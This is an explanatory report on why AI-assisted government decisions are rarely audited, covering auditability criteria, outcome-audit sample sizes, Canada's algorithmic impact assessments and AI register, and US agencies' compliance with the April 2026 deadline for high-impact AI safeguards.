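# Why AI-assisted government decisions are rarely audited even when they could be

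## What makes a government decision auditable, and what counts as an audit

Public agencies in many countries use software to help decide who gets a benefit or a visa, whose tax return to inspect and whom to investigate for fraud. Some of these systems learn patterns from past cases, while others only apply rules written by programmers. In the broad sense that covers both, an AI-assisted decision is an official decision about a person or an organisation in which software scores, ranks, flags, drafts or decides. Many of the systems keep records that an outsider could examine, and many fall under rules that require some kind of check. Independent examinations are still rare, partly because of what they need.

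Suppose that a man applies for housing benefit. (The case is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.) A model compares his application with old ones and gives it a risk score of 71 out of 100. The agency has set its threshold at 60, so the software flags the claim. An official opens the file, asks for three months of bank statements and, six weeks later, refuses the claim because of undeclared income. An auditor who wanted to know whether the agency treated him properly would need:

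- the version of the system that ran that day, because a model that the agency retrained in June may score a March claim differently
- the inputs as they stood when the model read them, including any figure that came from another agency
- the score and the threshold
- a record of what the official did with the flag: which documents they opened, what they asked for, whether they were free to set the flag aside
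- the final outcome, including any appeal that reversed the refusal
- the rule to test against, which might be the benefit statute, discrimination law or an accuracy target
- the legal power to see all of this

The auditor needs more than one file. To learn whether the score singles out people who have done nothing wrong, the auditor must also read claims that scored 40 and went straight to payment.

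A decision is auditable when the records, data, access and criteria needed to audit it exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's workings understandable to people. An agency that publishes its source code but deletes the inputs after thirty days has a transparent system whose past decisions cannot be audited. If an agency uses a neural network that nobody can explain but keeps every input, score and outcome, an auditor can still count the mistakes.

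*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what an auditor can conclude when a record is missing. The paper is about AI agents, programs that take actions such as sending email, but its method comes from ordinary assurance work and also applies to a benefits office. A statement about a system becomes auditable when someone fixes four things before reading the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "An official reviews every flagged application" is not auditable because it doesn't define a review or specify which months it covers. An auditable version would be "For every application flagged in March, an official opened the applicant's documents before refusing it," as long as the document server logs who opened what.

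Contradicting the statement takes less evidence than supporting it. A single refusal with no opened document contradicts it, provided that the server's log is complete for the period. To support it, the auditor needs evidence on every flagged application in March. If a storage failure has wiped the log for one afternoon and no violation has turned up elsewhere, the statement is what Zhao and colleagues call undecidable, and the auditor can only name the missing record. The strength of the evidence also depends on which system recorded it. A tick in a box marked "reviewed", stored by the same software that produced the flag, is weaker evidence than a log on a separate server, and neither shows what the official understood. From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems, a class that covers social welfare, to log events automatically. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the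 Act does not specify which records would be enough to support or contradict a given statement.

Courts review an agency's decision through the administrative record, the file they use to judge whether the agency acted rationally and lawfully. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI-assisted administration needs a new kind of record, because when a frontier AI model decides, its reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activation that people cannot currently interpret. If so, an auditor could not establish why the applicant scored 71, but could still use inputs, scores and outcomes to check how often applicants with such scores turned out to have undeclared income.

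In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups of people. A second network estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 queries, with access ranging from the prediction alone to the classifier's inner layers. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access did. Access was decisive in a different task, detecting whether a developer had reported a model's real response or substituted its response to another input. These classifiers are much simpler than a welfare system, but the result suggests that an agency's system can be usefully tested for unequal treatment even if the supplier keeps its code a trade secret, as long as the auditor can verify that the outputs are genuine.

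Even with complete records, an audit of one agency can miss a failure that arises between agencies. Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, list what a workable audit needs: an object to examine, inputs and outputs that the auditor can observe, a standard, and an accountable actor with the authority to respond. They interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh about records that one institution had issued and another would not accept, and found that both institutions had often followed their own rules. The same could happen to the housing applicant. If the tax office defines a year's income one way and the benefits agency's model relies on a different definition, an audit of either body may find nothing wrong.

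### Self-assessments, governance audits and outcome audits

In an audit, someone who did not build or run a system examines it or its decisions against stated criteria and reports the findings in writing. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit can excuse the harms it is supposed to reduce, because the agency gets credit for work it has not done.

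A self-assessment, meaning a risk or impact review by the agency that runs the system, does not meet the definition of an audit. The agency's own staff have full access and can stop a bad design before it affects anyone, and the completed form is evidence of which risks they considered. But they choose the questions and judge their own answers. Outsiders distrust even internal audits, which a separate team within the organisation carries out. Verma and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that organisations seldom share the results externally.

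A governance audit examines policies, inventories and procedures without testing individual decisions. The Australian National Audit Office published one in February 2025 on the country's tax office, which had 43 AI models it had built itself in production. The auditors found that 74% of the models lacked a completed data ethics assessment, which the tax office was meant to do itself, and they found no evidence of structured and regular monitoring of the models in use. These findings are serious, but they don't show whether any model had picked out the wrong taxpayers. The Auditor-General wrote in the foreword that the audit office will concentrate on governance while it builds the skills to test how AI tools operate in practice.

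Audits that cover whole countries are even further removed from individual decisions. For the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve members of EUROSAI, the association of European national audit offices, asked their governments more than 92 questions on topics including strategies, budgets, guidelines, security and staff. They found that agencies tended to measure their AI projects by efficiency and paid less attention to service quality, model performance or risk. That finding is useful to a parliament but not to the man who lost his housing benefit.

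His case needs an outcome audit, which tests the decisions themselves for accuracy, legality or unequal treatment. The auditor selects a set of past decisions, works out the right answer in each, and compares it with what the agency did. Done well, this gives an error rate and shows whom the errors affect. To find out why the errors happened and who should have caught them, the auditor has to go back to the procedures. An error rate measured on one version of a model may not hold after an update. Testing the model in isolation is also not enough, because a score harms nobody until an official acts on it. In its checklist for auditors, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) treats the training of an algorithm, its operation and the decisions that follow from it as separate stages, and asks auditors to inspect the system as the organisation actually uses it.

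### From systems in use to published audits

Audit coverage is the share of systems in use, or of the decisions they affect, audited in a given period. The table uses invented figures for a country with 100 systems in use and two published audits, and shows how the number falls from 100 to two.

| Stage | Systems left | The two published audits as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 100 | 2% |
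| Listed in a register | 60 | 3% |
| Classed as risky | 20 | 10% |
| Chosen for audit | 5 | 40% |
| Opened to the auditor | 3 | 67% |
| Reported on in public | 2 | 100% |

Forty of the 100 systems never appear on the register, the published list of algorithms or AI systems that a government uses (US agencies call theirs an inventory), so an auditor may not know they exist. The agencies class 40 of the 60 listed systems as low-risk, which exempts them from any duty that applies only to risky systems. The auditor has staff to examine five of the remaining 20 but cannot get access to two of them, perhaps because a supplier claims secrecy or because nobody kept the logs. One of the three audits that take place ends in a memorandum that the ministry files away.

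A minister in this country could correctly announce 10% coverage of risky systems, and an opponent could correctly answer that coverage of all systems is 2%. The 10% also counts only risky systems on the register. If the 40 unlisted systems include risky ones in the same proportion as the 60 listed, the country has about 33 risky systems and coverage of them is 6%. Most of the loss in coverage happens before auditors seek access, when agencies list and classify their systems and auditors choose among them. Disputes over access are visible, and they matter. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* argues that low access prevents some audits. In this example, though, opening all five chosen systems and publishing every result would raise coverage of all systems only from 2% to 5%.

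Counting decisions instead of systems can also change the result, because systems differ enormously in size. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) reports survey answers from 13 agencies. They had 112 automated decision processes, none of which used AI according to the agencies, and these processes handled 137 million decisions in 2019. The office examined three of the processes closely. The full Swedish text, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), gives their decision counts for 2019: 3.3 million on parental benefit, 6.7 million on personal income tax and 353,000 on learner's permits for drivers.

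Audits covered 3 of the 112 systems (2.7%) and 10.35 million of the 137 million decisions (7.6%). The three agencies ran 46 of the systems (41%), which produced 80% of all the fully automated decisions. An auditor with a small staff can therefore reach far more people by picking the big systems, but many small ones will then go unaudited for years. Neither percentage reflects how much is at stake in each decision, so a tax notice that confirms what someone declared counts the same as a refused benefit.

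The 7.6% counts decisions made under controls that an auditor examined, whether or not the auditor tested the decisions themselves. The office's criteria for correct decisions concerned the agencies' controls: who was responsible, how they managed risks and data quality, and whether they checked decisions afterwards. The office found that the agencies did little to check whether fully automated decisions had been correct.

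### How many decisions an outcome audit has to read

Testing decisions sounds like a huge undertaking when an agency makes millions of them a year. The statistics are kinder than that. Suppose that an auditor draws 300 housing decisions at random, reads every file and finds no error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one random decision is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The auditor looks for the error rate at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

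(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate is therefore probably below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the sample size, gives nearly the same answer (3/300, or 1%). Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and the methods guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

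The calculation does not depend on the size of the caseload, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A sample of 300 files gives as much information about the error rate among three million decisions as among thirty thousand. But the same uncertainty about the rate covers more decisions in a larger caseload, since 1% of Sweden's 3.3 million parental benefit decisions would be 33,000 wrong ones. A sample can also miss rare errors. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 300 will contain no errors about three times in four.

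Comparing two groups of people takes more files. Say that the agency wrongly refuses 5% of applicants born in the country and 10% of those born abroad. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it is real (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap (its significance level). The standard formula for the number of decisions in each group adds two constants that stand for those choices, 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power, and squares the sum. It then multiplies the result by the variability in the two groups and divides by the square of the gap:

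*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

*n* = 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

About 430 decisions in each group are enough, or 860 in all. If a trained reader needs an hour per file, which is only a guess, reading them all would take one person roughly half a year. Smaller gaps require many more decisions, because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the gap. Telling 5% from 6% takes over 8,000 decisions in each group.

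The arithmetic holds only if the draw is random and covers the right decisions. An auditor who samples only flagged applications learns nothing about the ones the software did not flag. If 2% of applicants were born abroad, a simple random sample would need about 21,500 files to include 430 of theirs. The auditor therefore has to sample each group separately, which requires a record of who belongs to which group. The guide for medical researchers warns that finding no harm does not prove there is none, and that readers should ask how thorough the search was. Much the same caution applies here. An auditor who only checks that each refusal letter cites the correct paragraph of the law will find few errors in any sample. Working out what the decision should have been takes longer and sometimes requires going back to the applicant.

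The test itself is often small, but getting lawful access to the files and establishing the right answer in each can take far more effort than one would expect from the statistics.

### Who could do it

Several kinds of auditor can examine government decisions. National audit offices, the state's independent external auditors, generally have a legal right to see agencies' records. Examples are the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Netherlands Court of Audit. Inspectors general oversee US federal agencies from within but are legally independent of them. Data protection authorities can examine systems that handle personal data. In one such case in Sweden, Computer Weekly reported, the benefits agency had suspended a risk profile and told the authority that it had no current plan to resume it. Ombudsmen start with complaints and can trace one person's case back to the system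 behind it. Consultancies examine systems for a fee, often for the agency that uses them. Researchers have the statistical skill but depend on data that an agency releases or a law opens to them. Journalists can investigate without an agency's invitation. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, reported racial bias that no official body had made public. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) credits third parties, including academics and reporters, with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm.

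Auditors already have methods they can use. The GAO has published a framework with questions and procedures for auditing government AI, and FedScoop listed inspectors general among those who had needed such a framework to make credible assessments of their own. The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its own framework before it examined nine algorithms. More recently, the UK's National Audit Office and its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands produced a shared audit catalogue. It covers a system from its data and development to live operation and includes a tool for collecting evidence.

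People who can apply these methods are scarce. All twelve countries in the EUROSAI audit reported a shortage of AI experts, and auditors may lack the skills to review even simple rule-based systems. Sweden has an inspectorate solely for social insurance. In April 2020 it told Riksrevisionen that it had never reviewed automated decision-making, either in general or in any particular process, and that it might need new skills to do so. By then, the parental benefit system had been making automated decisions for six years.

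## Canada: compulsory impact assessments and a public AI register

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to assess any new automated decision system before using it, and to publish the result. This requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The Secretariat is the central agency that sets management rules for other departments.

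The directive applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system is covered even if an official signs off on the decision. It is also covered if it only produces a score that an officer sees while deciding, so the housing applicant's 71 out of 100 would count. The directive includes simple rule-based systems if they stand in for human judgment, whereas the US minimum safeguards apply only to high-impact AI.

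The exclusions are large, though. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is excluded because of the law that created it, so a tool it uses to pick tax returns for inspection needs no assessment. The directive also excludes national security systems and systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly. One of these older systems is Canada's electronic travel authorization, in which software approves some applications from start to finish. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, an undated list of the immigration department's tools, marks an assessment as not required because the system is too old.

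### From answers to an impact level

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that a department completes about its own system. The version in use in May 2026, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these points, questions about the system's effects for 52, and a single question about the type of decision for 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks, such as consulting people or keeping an audit trail.

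The impact level depends on the risk score as a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high). A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. For example, a project with 95 risk points (56%) is at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score falls to 80.75 (48%), which is Level II.

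The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't describe. But for the risk questions, it means a department that knows little about its system may end up at a lower impact level than one that has looked into it.

The table lists the main duties that depend on the level, as set out in the 2023 text of the directive. The government amended the directive in June 2025.

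| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a public description of the system | Notice and a public description of the system |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
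| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

In the invented project, earning a 62nd mitigation point removes the requirement that a human make the final decision. Departments can also satisfy the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At every level, departments must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule and tell people how to challenge a decision.

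One published assessment covers a machine-learning tool for Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who have lost their jobs. The tool looks for cases where a recalculation would change nothing, according to the register entry quoted in *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of the federal AI register. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the tool, the department ticked a box for systems that analyze large data sets to categorize or triage. It explained that officers go ahead with the recalculation if the client asks about the file, and that a separate branch reviews contentious issues.

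The answers came to 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The mitigation score was too low for the 15% deduction, so the final score stayed at 30, which put the tool at Level I. On the current 169-point scale, 30 points is 18%. Scores from different years are not strictly comparable, since an earlier version of the assessment had only 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions. At Level I, the department does not have to get a peer review or notify clients, and the tool can run without direct human involvement. The department must still test and monitor the tool and publish a general explanation of common results.

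That may be a fair rating for a tool that mostly saves officers pointless work. Its typical mistake would be to set aside a claim that a recalculation would have changed. The client can get this corrected by asking, but Level I does not require the department to tell clients that the tool exists. An outcome audit would be easy to design. Auditors could recalculate a sample of 300 claims that the tool set aside and count how many changed, but Level I does not require anyone outside the department to do this.

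### How many systems have an assessment

Departments were slow to start, completing two assessments by October 2021, a year and a half after the duty took effect, according to *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* (Reevely, 2021). The immigration department had published seven by late September 2023, all at Level II, according to its reply to a question in Parliament, *CIMM* (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, 2023).

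In April 2024 the government's public collection held 18 impact assessments, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The article compared that figure with 303 automated tools that Joanna Redden of Western University had identified from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. Of these tools, 95% belonged to federal agencies. When asked about the gap, the government said many uses of AI have no direct impact on individuals or businesses. This is a reasonable point, since some uses don't call for a right of appeal, such as the food inspection agency's use of machine learning to track invasive plants.

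At least six more assessments have appeared on the Open Government Portal since then. Five cover remote reporting to the border agency (November 2024), a police transcription tool (December 2024), an immigration processing aid (March 2025), passport facial recognition (August 2025) and study permit extensions (November 2025). The latest of the six, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026), is dated 27 March 2026 and covers an assistant for handling public servants' pay. The total is now at least 24, unless departments have withdrawn some.

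The federal AI register, a separate list, had over 400 systems from 42 institutions when it came out on 28 November 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das and colleagues counted 409, of which 39% (about 160) were in production and 44% (about 180) in development. The register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. The government calls it a minimum viable product. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* explains that officials assembled it from existing sources, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests.

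The number of registered systems that make or support administrative decisions is unknown, as is the number of those that have an assessment. Das and colleagues mention a "limited presence" of completed assessments but give no count, and the fields they list for each entry include neither an impact level nor a link to an assessment. The ratio of 24 assessments to 160 systems in production, or 15%, is a poor estimate of compliance because many of the 160 are translation or legal research tools that probably need no assessment. Some assessed systems may also be missing from the register, because the directive covers software that isn't AI. Three of the immigration department's seven assessments in 2023 were for such software.

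The immigration department's own list gives a better picture, though only of that department. It includes nine tools for automated decision-making, and all but the old travel authorization system have a completed assessment. Of nine other tools that sort applications and assign them to officers, four have an assessment, four are marked "not required" and one has no entry. One of the four exempted tools sorts study permit applications by rules that officers wrote. The government's guide exempts sorting by rules that legislation defines, but it covers systems that rely on human-made criteria to replace or assist judgment. The department may well be right that assigning a file to an officer decides nothing, but it made that judgment about its own tool, and the register doesn't show how many other departments have done the same.

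### What the register's entries leave out

Das and colleagues read all 409 entries using a framework called ADMAPS, which covers a public-sector algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion left to staff. One author coded the descriptions, and the other three discussed and revised the codes. They also treated omissions as findings. They did not measure agreement between coders, so their interpretations are less reliable than their counts, which come from the register's own fields. They did not examine the systems themselves.

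The entries are fairly informative about what a system can do, who built it and what the department hopes to gain. Departments built 43.3% of the systems in-house and bought 38.1% from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. The entries have much less detail on how staff learn to use a system, how often it errs or what an officer does with its output, and 24.4% of them do not specify the data.

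The border agency's SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Das and colleagues could not tell from its entry whether a flag is advice to the officer or automatically triggers a check, which an auditor would need to know before judging any case. They also found no entry named Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, though they say it may be listed under another name.

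The headline figure, that 86.3% of the systems are for government employees, describes who operates the systems, not whom they affect. Border officers, for example, use SSAName3 to flag travellers.

The government plans a second version of the register by the end of 2026, and in June it reported that a draft was on schedule. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, it promises information on training data, quality assurance and bias. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, would also like a dashboard that tracks the entries over time. She points to the Dutch register as an example in *Canada's proposed AI Register*.

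### Who checks the answers

An assistant deputy minister in the department that wants the system is responsible for the assessment. The Secretariat maintains the questionnaire and, by its own account, oversees compliance. Yet the 2023 directive listed its duties as only guidance, upkeep of the questionnaire and work with partners, none of which involves verifying a department's answers. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed that assistant deputy ministers sign a summary confirming compliance, and that it publish a yearly digest of these summaries. The 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability, and departments must now approve their assessments as well as update them. A signature gives a named official a reason to be careful, but the department still certifies its own compliance.

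Peer reviewers come closer to an independent check. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks them to compare the department's answers with the evidence, confirm the impact level, and wait for the department to deal with any discrepancy before continuing. They then write a report. A thorough peer review would therefore qualify as an audit, but not as an outcome audit, because it happens before launch and reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's outputs.

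The department chooses the reviewers, pays any fee and writes the statement of work. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. It recommends using experts from outside the department and, where possible, paying their institution instead of them. The department also publishes the result, sometimes only as a plain-language summary, and it can reject recommendations if it gives reasons. Some reviews are partial. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the portal entry for its visitor visa triage, states that the peer review does not cover everything in the directive.

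A department's answers set the impact level, which determines whether a peer reviewer reads those answers. A department that understates the risks enough to reach Level I therefore avoids review by the person most likely to notice the understatement.

Penalties under the 2023 directive could include any measure in the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considered appropriate. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed dropping this clause because a broader policy already covers penalties. When a member of Parliament asked in 2023 about breaches and their consequences, the immigration department replied that no one had found it or its employees in non-compliance, and that it had a perfect score on the relevant questions in the Management Accountability Framework, the government's internal assessment of how departments are run. The department did not mention any independent test of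 the seven assessments.

### Before launch and after it

The government has a good argument for assessing systems early, when a department can still fix a bad design or drop it, and the peer review guide asks departments to start early enough for that. A questionnaire also takes little work, so it can cover small systems that no auditor would have time for, and publication gives outsiders something specific to dispute. The directive also provides for later audits. Departments must document the decisions their systems make, and when they buy proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outside auditors do so, which should make a supplier's claim of secrecy less of an obstacle in Canada than in many other places.

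Some early criticism led to changes. An internal review from March 2021, which Reevely obtained, warned that the directive did not cover hiring and other internal decisions, and the government's guide now includes federal employees. Scassa told Reevely that the reviewers had studied the directive's wording without asking whether anyone was using it. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, mandatory safety cases (documented, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe) and safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. These requirements seem excessive for a tool that sorts benefit claims. Departments already have to monitor outcomes, but the directive does not require anyone else to test the results once a system is running.

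The federal Auditor General could audit compliance with the directive but does not appear to have published such an audit. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada planned for 750 staff, a budget of C$136.2 million and at least 25 performance audits in 2025–26. It has tested related software. In a committee exchange on openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament cites the Auditor General's finding that the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot answered only two of six questions correctly. Six questions is a very small sample, and the directive does not cover the agency.

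Ontario's auditor has gone further. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario on 12 May 2026, examined how the province approves and monitors AI. It was mainly a governance audit, but the auditors also looked at the evidence for one system, which uses facial recognition to verify people's identity before they can register for online government services. The vendor's test reports had gaps that the ministry had not addressed. The auditors called for more testing for bias.

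## United States: the 2026 deadline for high-impact AI

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for their riskiest AI systems or stop using those systems. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set this deadline in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. Unlike Canada's directive, the memorandum does not exempt older systems.

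The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, health, job or access to government services. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including fraud detection in government services, risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, and job applicant screening. If an official decides that one of these uses does not meet the definition, they must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification.

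The memorandum does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, however much harm the software could do. It also excludes national security systems and exempts intelligence agencies from the safeguards.

### Seven safeguards and an internal reviewer

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before using it (an agency without access to the code, model or data must find another way, such as querying the system and studying its outputs)
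- complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights
- monitor performance and look for harm once the system is running
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment

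As part of the impact assessment, OMB requires a review by "an independent reviewer within the agency who has not been involved in the ...". This rules out the developers but not the office that runs the system. The reviewer looks for concerns or gaps in the assessment, and any comments go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk. OMB does not ask the reviewer to retest the model, read any decisions or publish anything.

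An agency can comply by having a colleague read the paperwork, so a completed review is not evidence of an audit. A reviewer from another office who checked the assessment against the memorandum and wrote up what was missing would come close to a small governance audit. Canada asks more of its peer reviewers than the United States does, because they are supposed to check the department's answers against the evidence.

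The public learns little about the independent review. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires agencies to complete nine fields about safeguards for each deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple choice, including the one on whether an independent review has taken place.

An agency can lawfully run a high-impact system without all the safeguards. Its chief AI officer can waive any of them for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must explain the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

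In all other cases, an agency whose system did not meet the requirements on 3 April had to "safely discontinue" it. Agencies documented their own compliance and had to be ready to report it to OMB. The memorandum does not require anyone outside the agency to test whether the safeguards work.

### What the 2025 inventory shows

Agencies began publishing their 2025 inventories in January 2026, and OMB combined them in April. The combined inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. It includes pilots, projects still in development and retired uses, but not uses by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

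Published growth rates for disclosed federal AI uses differ. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive puts it at 105% because it starts from a 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings' figures imply a 2024 total of about 2,130, since the 351 uses that agencies had flagged as risky that year made up 16.5% of the inventory. Brookings' rate is the better one to use because Brookings analysed the inventories themselves, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly the same rate. The lower 2024 total is probably an early count that missed late submissions.

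Even 69% is a poor measure of how fast the government is adopting AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it had started listing research and development projects, a spokeswoman told FedScoop. Without NASA, the increase would be about 51%.

Agencies labelled 445 of the uses high-impact, or 12.3% of the inventory. In 2024 they flagged 16.5% under the Biden administration's labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 215 of the 445. The Justice Department has 114, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. The 114 include software that predicts misconduct by newly admitted prisoners, which the Bureau of Prisons uses to assign security levels.

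The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has the longest list, with 447 uses, but only two are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. Both were still in development. Agencies must complete the nine fields only for deployed high-impact uses, so HHS did not have to report on safeguards for any system in operation.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This figure reflects only what agencies reported. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it, or reported a test that was done poorly.

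Brookings' 85% figure also seems to predate some of the updates that agencies made around the deadline, when the VA filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. If Brookings had counted those 90 as complete, they would have been less than 15% of all deployed high-impact uses, which would put the total above 600. Agencies reported only 445 high-impact uses across all stages.

### What agencies did at the deadline

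For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had prepared and compared the replies with the inventories. The table shows where the agencies stood in April 2026.

| Agency | What it did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Reported all safeguards in place for its one high-impact use, and said it had paused or stopped any use that fell short | Nothing, by its own account |
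| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Nothing, by its own account |
| NASA | Reported safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, previously a pilot | No information on appeals for the other two |
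| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records management system | Its one deployed high-impact use did not meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools | Gave FedScoop no comment |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory and said it had not had to stop any use | The inventory had no risk labels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update | Gave FedScoop no comment |

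The VA did the most. Its 90 uses include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. NASA's spokesperson and its inventory contradict each other, which shows that an agency's general assurance means little without inventory entries to support it. The missing updates matter more than the number of agencies alone would indicate, because Justice and Homeland Security run many of the government's law enforcement systems. MeriTalk reported that, before the deadline, the FBI had not completed the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

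Removing a label can be a sensible correction, as it seems to have been for the Energy Department's Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant once classed as high-impact. But agencies also have an incentive to remove labels in less clear cases, because a system without the label needs no waiver, and a waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a yearly renewal. FedScoop found very few waivers. In the one it described, the Energy Department waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the review wasn't required anyway.

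### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active high-impact uses in January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One was Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had used the app since May 2025. Eight months later, it had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

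DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. It generally filled in the missing fields, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported, but it also changed what some systems were called:

- Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already published.
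- ICE moved a licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status. It deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE retired a tool that screened résumés and another called Hurricane Score. Since February 2019, Hurricane Score had rated non-citizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact, the only change in that direction.

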